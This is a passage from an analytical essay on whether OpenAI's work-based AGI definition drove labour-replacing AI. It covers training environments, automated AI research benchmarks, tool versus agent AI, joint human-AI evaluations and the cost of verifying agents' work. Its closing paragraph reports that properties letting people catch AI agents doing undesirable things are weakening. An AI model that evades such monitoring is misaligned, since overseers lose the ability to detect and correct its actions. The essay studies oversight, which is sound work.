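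This goal might not change much in practice. OpenAI already says that automating AI research, if it does so responsibly, will lead to models that improve human welfare, so it could adopt the goal and carry on with the same projects. A goal of making people better at their jobs would rule out more projects, and a company could check whether it was meeting it.

### Two replies

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb reply to Brynjolfsson in *The Turing Transformation* (2023) that automating one person's task can augment another person. London taxi drivers spend years memorising the city's streets. A navigation app automates that part of the job, which makes their knowledge less valuable but lets many other drivers do similar work without knowing the streets. Agrawal and colleagues therefore think we should judge AI by its results, not by whether its designers set out to copy a human task.

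This is a good reply to anyone who thinks automating tasks is always bad for workers, but it is less reassuring about AGI as OpenAI defines it. The app helped new drivers because they still had the driving to do. If the car also drives itself, the app no longer helps them. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu make the related objection that economists who model AI as a tool, or a "bicycle for the mind", assume people will keep supplying the judgement, when agents that can plan and learn increasingly supply it themselves.

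The other reply is that companies would build autonomous agents under any definition, because employers will pay for them and developers know how to train them. Catalini and colleagues call the debate over what counts as AGI a distraction. In their view, what matters is whether people can measure a task's results, because any task they can measure is open to automation, however prestigious it used to be.

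They are probably right that measurement is important, but the definition could still matter, because somebody has to decide which work to measure. OpenAI paid experts to turn their own jobs into test tasks for GDPval, and a company that defined AGI by puzzles would have had less reason to do so. If work becomes easier to automate once someone has measured it, a work-based definition could speed up automation by encouraging companies to measure more work.

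### What laboratories pay for

A company's spending is better evidence of its priorities than its charter. Laboratories now buy simulated workplaces in which models practise tasks through reinforcement learning. AI News' *Silicon Valley bets big on environments to train AI agents* (2025) describes them as simulating what an agent would do in a real software application. Palazzolo's *'Reinforcement Learning Gym' Startup, Buoyed by Labs' Appetite For Training Data* reports that AI developers pay start-ups to copy programs such as Excel and the customer-tracking software Salesforce. One of these start-ups, Fleet, has reached a valuation of $750 million.

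SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that a copy of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI bought hundreds of them to develop ChatGPT Agent. Two hundred would cost $4 million, which is very little for OpenAI. Some suppliers copy food delivery sites such as Uber Eats, and an agent that orders dinner for its user saves them an errand but doesn't do anyone's job.

Training a model to use Excel could also produce either an assistant or a replacement, depending largely on what is rewarded. If the model is rewarded only for a correct final spreadsheet, training gives it no incentive to learn when to consult the person it is working for.

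The largest reported sum is from Anthropic, which doesn't use OpenAI's definition. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. According to TMTPost's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*, a Chinese business report from September 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, came to define its market, and OpenAI lost its lead in coding models to Anthropic.

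The comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic is the most useful one available, and it suggests that laboratories don't need a work-based definition to pursue labour substitution. However, the two companies are not independent. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so OpenAI's definition may have influenced Anthropic indirectly. The companies also compete for the same customers, which would produce the same similarity even without the definition.

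Some founders go further than the Charter. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, and two colleagues started Mechanize in 2025 explicitly to automate all work. They described their potential market as everything workers earn, about $18 trillion a year in the United States alone. A market that size could attract an entrepreneur who has no opinion about what AGI means.

The timing doesn't suggest a strong effect either. When OpenAI published its definition in 2018, its researchers were training AI to play a video game. The rush to buy copies of office software came about seven years later, when models had become good enough to use it. This delay fits the simpler explanation that companies started automating office work when they could. It doesn't prove that the definition had no effect, because OpenAI could hardly have trained office agents much earlier.

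### What workers want and what start-ups build

Most start-ups have no charter that defines AGI, so their products suggest what the market produces without one. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) compared those products with what workers want. They surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 computer-based tasks from O\*NET. Each worker talked about their job in a recorded interview and considered whether they enjoyed each task and worried about losing their job. The workers then rated, from 1 to 5, how much they wanted an AI system to do the task completely. Separately, 52 AI experts rated how well the AI systems of early 2025 could do the tasks.

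Workers' average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of tasks. Shao and colleagues combined the two sets of ratings to divide the tasks into four zones.

| Zone | Workers' desire for automation | AI's ability | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Green light" | Higher | Higher | 43.1% |
| "Red light" | Lower | Higher | 31.6% |
| "R&D opportunity" | Higher | Lower | 12.7% |
| "Low priority" | Lower | Lower | 12.6% |

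They then used a language model to match tasks to the products of 1,723 AI companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator. In 41.0% of the matches, the task was in the "red light" or "low priority" zone, where workers were less keen on automation. Shao and colleagues present this as a critical mismatch between investment and workers' wishes.

However, those two zones, where workers were less keen, contain 44.2% of all the tasks. If the start-ups had chosen tasks at random, slightly more of their matches would have been there. Shao and colleagues found no significant difference between the zones in the average number of companies per task. So the start-ups seem to have paid little attention to what workers want, but they didn't favour the tasks that workers would rather keep.

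The matching also can't show whether a product replaces anyone. The language model matched a product to a task according to whether the people who do that task were among the product's intended users. An assistant for accountants would count, but a system that lets an employer do without accountants might not, because no accountant would use it. The study may therefore have missed some of the products that matter most for labour substitution.

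Wanting AI to do a task is also different from wanting to be replaced. Tax preparers gave the highest possible rating to having AI schedule their appointments, presumably because they would rather spend the time on tax work. In 69% of the responses that favoured automation, workers said it would free up time for more valuable work. Workers in arts, design and media were much less enthusiastic, giving positive ratings to automating only 17.1% of their tasks.

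Shao and colleagues also asked how much people and AI should work together on each task. Workers in 47 of the 104 occupations most often chose an equal partnership. On nearly half of all tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. A company that builds whatever AI can do alone will therefore often build something different from what workers say they want. But workers' knowledge of AI varied, and the employers who buy the software may not want what workers want.

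The start-ups mostly served people in software and business analysis, and research papers on AI agents also focused on computing. These fields are much narrower than "most economically valuable work". Anyone guided by that phrase would look at wages across the whole economy, including healthcare and education. Founders and researchers seem to have started with work they understood and could easily check.

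### The AI researcher

OpenAI itself has concentrated on one occupation, AI research. In October 2025 Sam Altman said it was plausible that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He called these goals the "core thrust of our research program", according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). The Information described AI that can do research to improve itself as a long-standing "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI.

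Three days after GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI announced that it had met its first goal, to build an AI research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. That figure measures how long the agents ran, so it doesn't show that they did three quarters of the research. Over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Researchers also gave agents very little high-level planning to do.

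Even so, agents have begun to replace some of the help that colleagues used to give each other. Several teams at OpenAI held regular sessions for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents became good at solving the same problems, and one team stopped holding the sessions so that it could work on other improvements.

OpenAI sorted its agents' work using a list of AI research tasks that Epoch AI had modelled on O\*NET. Sorting work this way applies the method of a work-based definition to a single job. Anthropic tests part of the same job with a benchmark it built called TASTE, which uses 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and takes experienced researchers' preferences as the standard.

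Automating AI research also matters for safety, because AI that can improve AI might advance faster than people can develop safeguards. OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all treat automated AI research as an important capability to track in their safety frameworks.

#### TasteVal

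TasteVal measures a part of research that coding tests leave out. Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and they test the last two. In each of eight AI research tasks, the model decides what experiments to run, and the same separate AI system always codes and runs them. The model can use one high-end GPU for up to 40 hours.

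Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, with the same AI system writing their code. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. The main result is a "compute multiplier":

$$m = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}}{C_{\text{model}}}$$

Here C is the computing time each needs to reach the same score. If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2, so the model's taste has the same effect as doubling the speed of the hardware.

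The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, mostly because of the expert's salary. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The models' final scores have not improved faster in the same way. Relative to the experts, they have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. So the newest models reach a good result much sooner than before, but their final results have improved at a steadier pace.

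The tasks are also tidier than most research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid how they would score the work on four of them, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. They also checked 540 of the models' chosen submissions for ideas with no precedent in the literature and found none, but the experts' submissions contained none either.

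TasteVal does not test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving, which OpenAI still leaves to people. Like the benchmarks in the previous section, it does not measure how well people and models work together, because the experts had to design their experiments and interpret the results without AI. An expert and a model might do better together, since the best experts checked how much results varied by chance, which Claude Fable 5.1 rarely did.

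#### Is this still the Charter's idea?

An automated AI researcher would still be compared with people at a job, but AI researchers are a tiny part of the workforce. A system that outperformed all of them would be far from outperforming people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI also says it wants the automated researcher to work "under human supervision", whereas its Charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems".

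The new target is closer to Karnofsky's idea of transformative AI. A system could qualify as transformative by doing all the work of human scientists on one sufficiently important technology. The target also has an older source, the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines. A laboratory could get the idea of an automated researcher from that argument without reading a definition of AGI based on work.

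The two goals are connected, because an automated researcher could help build systems for every other job. Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation and not a forecast, but it shows why this occupation matters more than its size suggests. A company that wanted AGI in OpenAI's sense would have good reason to automate AI research first, and so would a company that only wanted to build better models than its rivals.

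### How much the definition explains

Nobody has published evidence that OpenAI chose or turned down a project because of its definition of AGI. Its leaders also use the term too loosely for it to help much in setting a budget. TMTPost reports that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, estimated in August 2026 that OpenAI had come 80% of the way to AGI, a figure no outsider can check. Altman then dismissed announcements of AGI as an irrelevant marketing term.

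TMTPost still finds the definition useful in practice because it lets OpenAI measure progress by finished tasks and revenue instead of having to answer harder questions about generality. GDPval is the best example, and the place where the definition most plausibly made a difference. But OpenAI reported no GDPval result when it released Astra, which would be a strange omission if the definition strongly influenced how OpenAI judges its models.

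OpenAI's contract with Microsoft could have given the definition more influence on research. But after the contract's AGI clause ended in April 2026, OpenAI kept both of its dates for automating research, and its researchers' use of agents continued to grow.

The evidence therefore suggests that the definition has done little to cause the push to replace workers. Wages, competition and the ease of training models on checkable work would probably have produced most of that push anyway, as they seem to have done at Anthropic. The definition may have modestly affected what OpenAI measures, and perhaps who wanted to work there. This assessment could change if, for example, internal records showed that OpenAI rejected a promising tool for accountants because it would not count as progress towards AGI.

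## Have systems that assist people and keep them in charge been neglected?

The push to replace workers could have drawn talent and money away from a different kind of AI, even if OpenAI's definition did little to cause that push. Critics usually describe the alternative as systems that help people and leave them in charge, but a system can do one without the other. An assistive system is built to augment people, while an oversight-preserving system lets people check, correct and stop what it does.

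A system can assist people without keeping them in charge. A doctor might ask a chatbot about a rare drug interaction and act on an answer that she has no way to judge and nobody has checked. A system can also replace workers and still be well overseen. Her hospital could replace six billing clerks with an agent that logs every payment, holds large ones for approval and stops when a manager tells it to.

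| | People can check, correct and stop it | People can't reliably do so |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps a person do the work** | A spelling checker | A chatbot giving advice its user can't judge |
| **Does the work instead** | A billing agent with logs and approvals | An agent whose output nobody reads |

Driverless cars are a real example of AI replacing human drivers while people still supervise it. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that operators monitor the fleets and regulators set the rules.

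Oversight also involves people other than the user. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, divides it into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Developers and governments are responsible for most of this, so a user can feel fully in charge of an assistant that nobody has audited properly.

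### Proposals for a different kind of AI

The idea of building computers to assist people is about as old as AI research. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported that when he timed his own work, about 85% of his thinking time went on getting into a position to think, for example by finding data or plotting graphs. He wanted computers to do that part, while people set the goals, came up with hypotheses and judged the results. But he did not expect this partnership to last for ever, because he thought machines might eventually outdo the brain at most things, though that might take ten years or 500.

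Douglas Engelbart, an engineer, set out a similar programme in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He wanted to make people better at understanding and solving complex problems. In 1968 he demonstrated a mouse, linked documents and a way for two people in different places to work on the same text. If we count everything that descends from that demonstration, assistive computing makes up most of the software industry and has hardly been neglected.

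Later proposals had more to do with control. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), four years before he defined transformative AI, Holden Karnofsky criticised the organisation that became MIRI for overlooking what he called "tool AI". His example was Google Maps, which works out a good route, shows it to the driver and lets her decide. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive. A tool would only report the best action, the reasons for it and some alternatives.

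Eric Drexler proposed a larger version of this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He described general ability as a collection of services. One might translate, another design circuits, a third test the designs, and others develop new services as people wanted them. Together they could do anything a single superintelligent agent could, without any one of them pursuing long-term goals. A collection of narrow programs could also pass Nilsson's employment test, which was a flaw in the test, but Drexler sees an advantage in keeping services separate because people can inspect and replace each one. His services could still take over every job in the economy, so his proposal is much more about oversight than about assistance.

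Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer, and his colleagues took the idea of a machine without goals furthest in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part of their "Scientist AI" would produce theories to explain what it observes, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. It would not act in the world. Scientists could use it for research, and companies could use it as a guardrail, blocking an agent's action if the Scientist AI estimated too high a chance of harm. The guardrail would be useful only if somebody was also building agents, which Bengio and his colleagues evidently expect.

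Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, reads the "A" in AGI as "autonomous". In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad abilities and high intelligence in one system, and that systems lacking at least one of these are much easier for people to control. He would therefore withhold full autonomy from the most capable general systems, using legal limits on computing power and strict liability for developers who combine all three. OpenAI's Charter includes high autonomy in its definition of the AGI it aims for, so Aguirre's proposal would forbid almost exactly the kind of system the Charter describes.

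### Do tools turn into agents?

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that such tools would become agents. His economic argument is that a trading firm that waits for a person to approve each trade will lose to one that doesn't, and that the same pressure exists wherever speed or labour costs matter. His technical argument is that a system that can choose its own actions also becomes better at answering questions, because it can decide what to look up, which calculation to run and how long to keep thinking. A developer who only wanted the best tool would therefore have reason to build an agent.

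This was a good prediction of what companies would build. Chatbots now search the web and run code before they answer. According to Anthropic (2026), people mostly used its model Claude for conversation in mid-2025, but a year later sessions increasingly consisted of long tasks that an agent carried out.

Drexler's work suggests one reply, that a system can act within a task without having open-ended goals. A trading program can buy and sell in milliseconds and be unable to do anything else. Firms would get the speed Gwern describes from many limited agents, and might never need a general one. But customers also like having one system that does everything, because otherwise they would have to choose and connect the services themselves.

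Scientist AI has a similar problem. Someone could ask it which action would best achieve a goal, take that action and repeat the process. The combination would behave like an agent even though the AI itself had no goals. A safe design doesn't stop people from building an unsafe system around it, which is a good argument for also having rules about its use.

Aguirre can accept nearly everything Gwern says about incentives. If companies will build autonomous systems whenever doing so is profitable, voluntary restraint won't work, and governments have to change which systems are profitable to build. Pharmaceutical companies could sell new drugs sooner if they skipped clinical trials, but governments don't let them. It is much less certain whether governments could enforce such limits on AI across many countries.

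Gwern's economic argument also depends on how quickly mistakes become visible. A trading firm finds out within minutes that its program is losing money, but a law firm that files unchecked contracts may not discover the mistakes for years, so removing the lawyer to save time could turn out to be very expensive. Where mistakes are hard to see, tools are more likely to remain in use, provided the firm itself pays for the mistakes.

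### Scoring a person and an AI together

Benchmarks such as GDPval measure AI systems against people. In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) instead propose centaur evaluations, in which a person and an AI system solve a task together and receive one score. The proposal follows from Brynjolfsson's earlier worry that workers lose bargaining power when machines can replace them.

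Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* explains what such a test has to specify. The organisers decide who takes part and with what training, what the person and the AI can each see and do, and how to score the result. They can also keep transcripts to find out where the partnership went wrong. The score for a given AI model, *i*, is

$$Y = f_i(K, L)$$

Y is how well the team does, K is how much computing the model may use, and L is how many minutes the person may spend. Setting K to zero gives the score of a person working alone, and setting L to zero gives the score of the AI alone. Invented scores show how scoring the team can change which model looks best.

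| | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 80 | 82 |
| Model B | 50 | 70 | 90 |

An ordinary benchmark would rank Model A first because it scores 80 alone. But a person would score 90 working with Model B and only 82 with Model A, perhaps because Model B gives clearer explanations or signals when its answers are uncertain. This reversal could happen in practice. Kulveit and colleagues cite experiments by Bansal and others in which maximizing a model's accuracy on its own could make the team of person and model less useful, because people found it harder to predict when the more complex model would be wrong.

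The formula can also show how much the score improves when the person spends more time. If she spends ten more minutes and the score rises by five points, each extra minute adds half a point. If more of her time adds nothing, the test has shown that her help is unnecessary, and her employer can see that result too. So a centaur evaluation can reward developers for making good assistants, but it can't guarantee that people will remain useful.

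Haupt and Brynjolfsson mainly want to steer development towards augmentation. Kulveit and colleagues share that aim but put more weight on the abilities that joint tests would encourage, such as asking good questions, admitting uncertainty and helping the user learn. They would therefore score not only the finished work but also things such as how much mental effort the person needs, whether she relies on the AI when she should, whether she feels in control, and how well the pair recovers from misunderstandings.

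They also observe that safety researchers already run one kind of test on people and AI models together. To find out whether a model could help someone design a biological weapon, it makes sense to study what a person can do with it, since testing the model alone could greatly underestimate the risk.

The most obvious objection to centaur evaluations is that they take more time and money. A laboratory can run an ordinary benchmark overnight, but a centaur evaluation needs paid participants and often ethical approval. Kulveit and colleagues suggest testing models alone first, then with simulated people, and with real participants only when a system is close to release. They admit that simulated people probably don't get tired, emotional or biased in the ways real people do. The Stanford lab likewise says that no widely trusted simulator of human partners exists yet.

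Researchers in human–computer interaction have established ways of measuring trust and mental effort, so other critics might say they solved this problem long ago. But those methods rely on surveys or trained observers. Kulveit and colleagues think a public ranking, which might receive hundreds of anonymous entries, would need measures that a computer could take from logs. Researchers should check that such a measure reflects something real before they train a model to improve it.

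### What happens when people work with AI

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to test whether a person with an AI does better than either alone. On average, people with AI did better than people without it, by 0.64 standard deviations. But the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations.

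The results depended on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When people were better, adding the AI tended to help, presumably because they could tell which of its suggestions to ignore. When the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the result worse, since people sometimes overruled it when it was right. Human-AI teams also did worse at making decisions, such as classifying images, than at creating things. Most of these experiments predate today's models, and only about a tenth of the results concerned creative work, which is much closer to how people use AI now. They are good evidence that adding a person doesn't automatically improve an AI's work, but a poor guide to how large the effect is today.

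METR's trials with software developers show how hard it has become to measure how much AI helps people work. In early 2025, METR had experienced developers choose tasks from their own open-source projects and randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Critics of AI quoted the result widely, but it applies to the tools of early 2025.

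METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part before, and their tasks now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The other 47 developers' tasks took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result was statistically significant.

METR considers the new figures unreliable, and they probably understate how useful AI was. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and the pay had fallen from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take him two hours with AI but 20 without it, so the trial couldn't measure those savings. Some developers also worked on something else while their agents ran, which made their reported times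 hard to interpret.

A fixed task avoids some of these problems. In November 2026, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* reported a pilot in which every participant spent eight hours trying to make the same AI training script run faster. METR randomly gave each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Comparing a newer assistant with an older one is useful for tracking progress, but it can't show how much better people do with AI than without it.

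*CentaurEval* (2025) compares all the conditions that Haupt and Brynjolfsson asked for. On its coding tasks, experts working alone solved 19% on average, AI alone solved under 1%, and experts working with AI solved 31%. Software engineers took about 43 minutes with AI and 49 without it, so most of the benefit was in how often they succeeded, not how fast they worked. To bring out this benefit, the designers looked for tasks that AI would nearly always fail alone. The results therefore show that people and AI can do better together than either can alone, but not that they usually do.

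Whether a language model improves a person's work can also depend on which of them writes the first draft. Kulveit and colleagues describe a study of creative writing in which non-experts came closer to expert quality when they wrote the text themselves and a model commented on it. Experts did worse when the model wrote the draft, because they tended to stay too close to it.

### What gets tested, funded and used

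Benchmarks provide the best evidence for the neglect claim. GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and METR's time horizons all measure AI working alone. *Kolab* (2026), which studies people and agents working together on long projects, cites 12 works in its review of the field on testing autonomous agents across desktop programs, business software, scientific computing and professional documents. The list is one team's selection and not a complete count, but it fits what Haupt and Brynjolfsson describe. The Stanford lab's own centaur evaluations are still in preparation.

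Researchers have begun to fill this gap, releasing at least seven benchmarks of people and AI working together between December 2025 and October 2026. Besides CentaurEval and Kolab, these include *GIM* (2026), which scores people using AI on the same scale as AI models alone, with one entry for the average of 195 participants and another for the best 15. For the *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026), 29 teams spent ten days on data science problems using any AI tools they liked, and the organisers later worked out where AI systems alone would have ranked among them.

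Other benchmarks examine the collaboration itself. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tests whether a person and an AI can build the shared beliefs and goals they need to coordinate and to repair misunderstandings. *RealCLI* (2026) scores agents on both results and collaboration in the same realistic tasks. Across 33 set-ups, agents with similar success rates sometimes worked with people very differently, which a benchmark that scored only results would have missed.

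Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, found something similar when they tested 19 models on 240 teamwork tasks, such as refusing an unsafe shortcut or checking work left by a weaker model. General capability predicted much of a model's score, but models with nearly the same capability differed by up to 11 points. More capable models will therefore tend to be better teammates even if nobody aims for this, but developers who do aim for it could probably improve teamwork a good deal more.

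Even tests of collaboration don't always put the person in charge. *HAS-Bench* (2026) defines several levels of human participation, from an agent working alone to a person directing everything, but its experiments leave out the last level because it "reduces the agent to an assistant under continuous human control". Leaving it out is sensible for studying equal partnership, but such an assistant is more or less what Licklider wanted.

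Funding is much harder to count, because the same model can be used to help an accountant or to replace her. There seems to be no published figure for how much money goes to each use. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025 to develop Scientist AI, reportedly started with about $30 million in donations, while Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending $1 billion or more on training environments. Research on AI that doesn't act therefore seems very small by the industry's standards. The comparison is little evidence of how much funding assistive products get, since models trained in those environments could be used either way.

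The best evidence against the neglect claim comes from AI products and how people use them. Many of the most widely used ones, including chatbots, translation tools and programs that suggest code as a person types, let the user decide what to do with the output. Anthropic has published the most detailed data on how people use one of these products, its chatbot Claude. It counts a conversation as augmentation if the user works on a task together with Claude, learns something or has Claude check their work, and as automation if the user hands over the task with little further input. Anthropic separately measures use by businesses that connect their own software to Claude through an interface called an API.

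| Period | Augmentation on Claude.ai | Automation through the API |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 47% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 52% | Still dominant |
| February 2026 | 53% | Sharply lower |

The figures for 2025 come from several reports by Anthropic and its economic researchers, and PPC Land, a trade news site, reported the 53%. People on Claude.ai use the same model to get help about as often as to hand over work, while businesses automate much more. Anthropic (2026) reported that automation through the API had fallen sharply by February, but PPC Land attributes this to changes in how workflows are classified. Anthropic's coding agent splits its work into many small requests, which makes shares of traffic hard to compare over time.

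The labels are also imperfect. Anthropic classifies a conversation as automation when someone asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual, although that person is still in charge of the email. Counting conversations gives a five-minute chat the same weight as a session in which an agent writes software for hours, so the share of work that people hand over could rise while the share of conversations labeled automation stayed the same.

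The design of an AI product seems to affect whether people collaborate with it or delegate to it. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Sessions with its agent, Claude Code, scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in its chat and office products. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of discussion in the chat and office products but a single instruction in Claude Code. Much of the difference remained when both used the same model.

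Experience with AI may make people less likely to delegate work to it. People who had used Claude for at least six months were more likely to refine work over several rounds and much less likely to delegate it outright, although people who use a product for that long may be unusual to begin with. In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, over half hoped for a future economy in which they collaborated with AI on meaningful work or their careers still mattered. Just over half wanted AI to automate the tedious parts of their jobs. Some respondents must have wanted both, and the two wishes are compatible.

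AI that assists existing workers can still reduce the number of jobs by substituting for people who would otherwise have been hired. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, reports few layoffs but less hiring. If an assistant lets five engineers do the work of six, all five may be happy with it, but the company may not hire a sixth.

Companies have not neglected assistive products, though they are now making these products more autonomous. The claim of neglect is much more convincing for tests of how well people and AI work together, which were scarce until about a year ago, and for systems designed from the start to have no goals of their own.

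### When checking becomes the bottleneck

As agents do more, the people in charge of them have more to check. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. The cost of automation falls as computing gets cheaper and models learn more. The cost of verification falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. They use these two costs to divide work into four zones.

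| | Affordable to verify | Unaffordable to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | "Safe industrial" | "Runaway risk" |
| **Hard to automate** | "Human artisan" | "Pure tacit" |

Suppose a lawyer charges $400 to draft a contract. If an agent drafts it for $50 and the lawyer checks it for $200, the total is $250. A year later the agent charges $5 and the total is $205. A cheaper agent could then save at most another $5, whereas skipping the check would save $200. As agents get better, human checking makes up more of the remaining cost, just as review time sets a minimum for the total time in GDPval's calculation.

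Skipping the check may still be a bad idea. If one unchecked contract in 100 contains a mistake that costs $50,000, skipping the check costs an average of $500 per contract, more than the $200 it saves. But if the law firm's clients bear three quarters of that loss, the firm loses only $125 per contract on average and comes out ahead. Catalini and colleagues argue that deploying AI without verifying its work is therefore rational for individual companies but harmful to everyone else, and they want liability rules that make companies pay for such losses.

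Catalini and colleagues also think that keeping a "human in the loop" will become harder over time. People learn to judge work by first doing the routine version of it, so a company that automates its junior jobs will eventually run short of people who can check the agents. They call this the "missing junior loop". Meanwhile, experienced staff record what they know to train AI systems, which reduces the need for those staff. Using AI to check other AI may not solve the problem, because both systems may miss the same mistakes.

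The theory fits what has happened in software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 300 million work events at 718 firms, using differences in when the firms adopted AI coding tools. Agents made programmers more productive at writing code, but the gains didn't fully carry over to finished software or employment. Checking took up part of the time the agents had saved, as code reviews took longer and attracted more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

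Anthropic, where staff use agents very heavily, has run into the same limit on attention. By August 2026, its interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*). Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many had started building tools to keep track of the agents instead. Output per person rose despite this limit, with more code written and more sales closed. But the company was also hiring for a smaller share of junior technical jobs, which is consistent with the missing junior loop.

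In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) compares this with safety researchers' finding since the 1980s that automation changes people's work more than it reduces it. He notes that Anthropic's agents spend more time waiting for people than working, and that Wilmers and colleagues never discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. He is right to raise this, because an idle agent costs much less than an idle employee, and a company that measures its success by how busy its agents are will be tempted to treat careful checking as a delay.

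More time for checking helps only if people can tell when something is wrong, and this is also becoming harder. The UK AI Security Institute warned in May 2026 that the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode without effective intervention. It has since tracked the properties that let people catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening in the leading models, some faster than the institute had expected. A company can still require a person to approve everything such a model does, but that approval is a weaker safeguard if the person is less likely to notice a problem.
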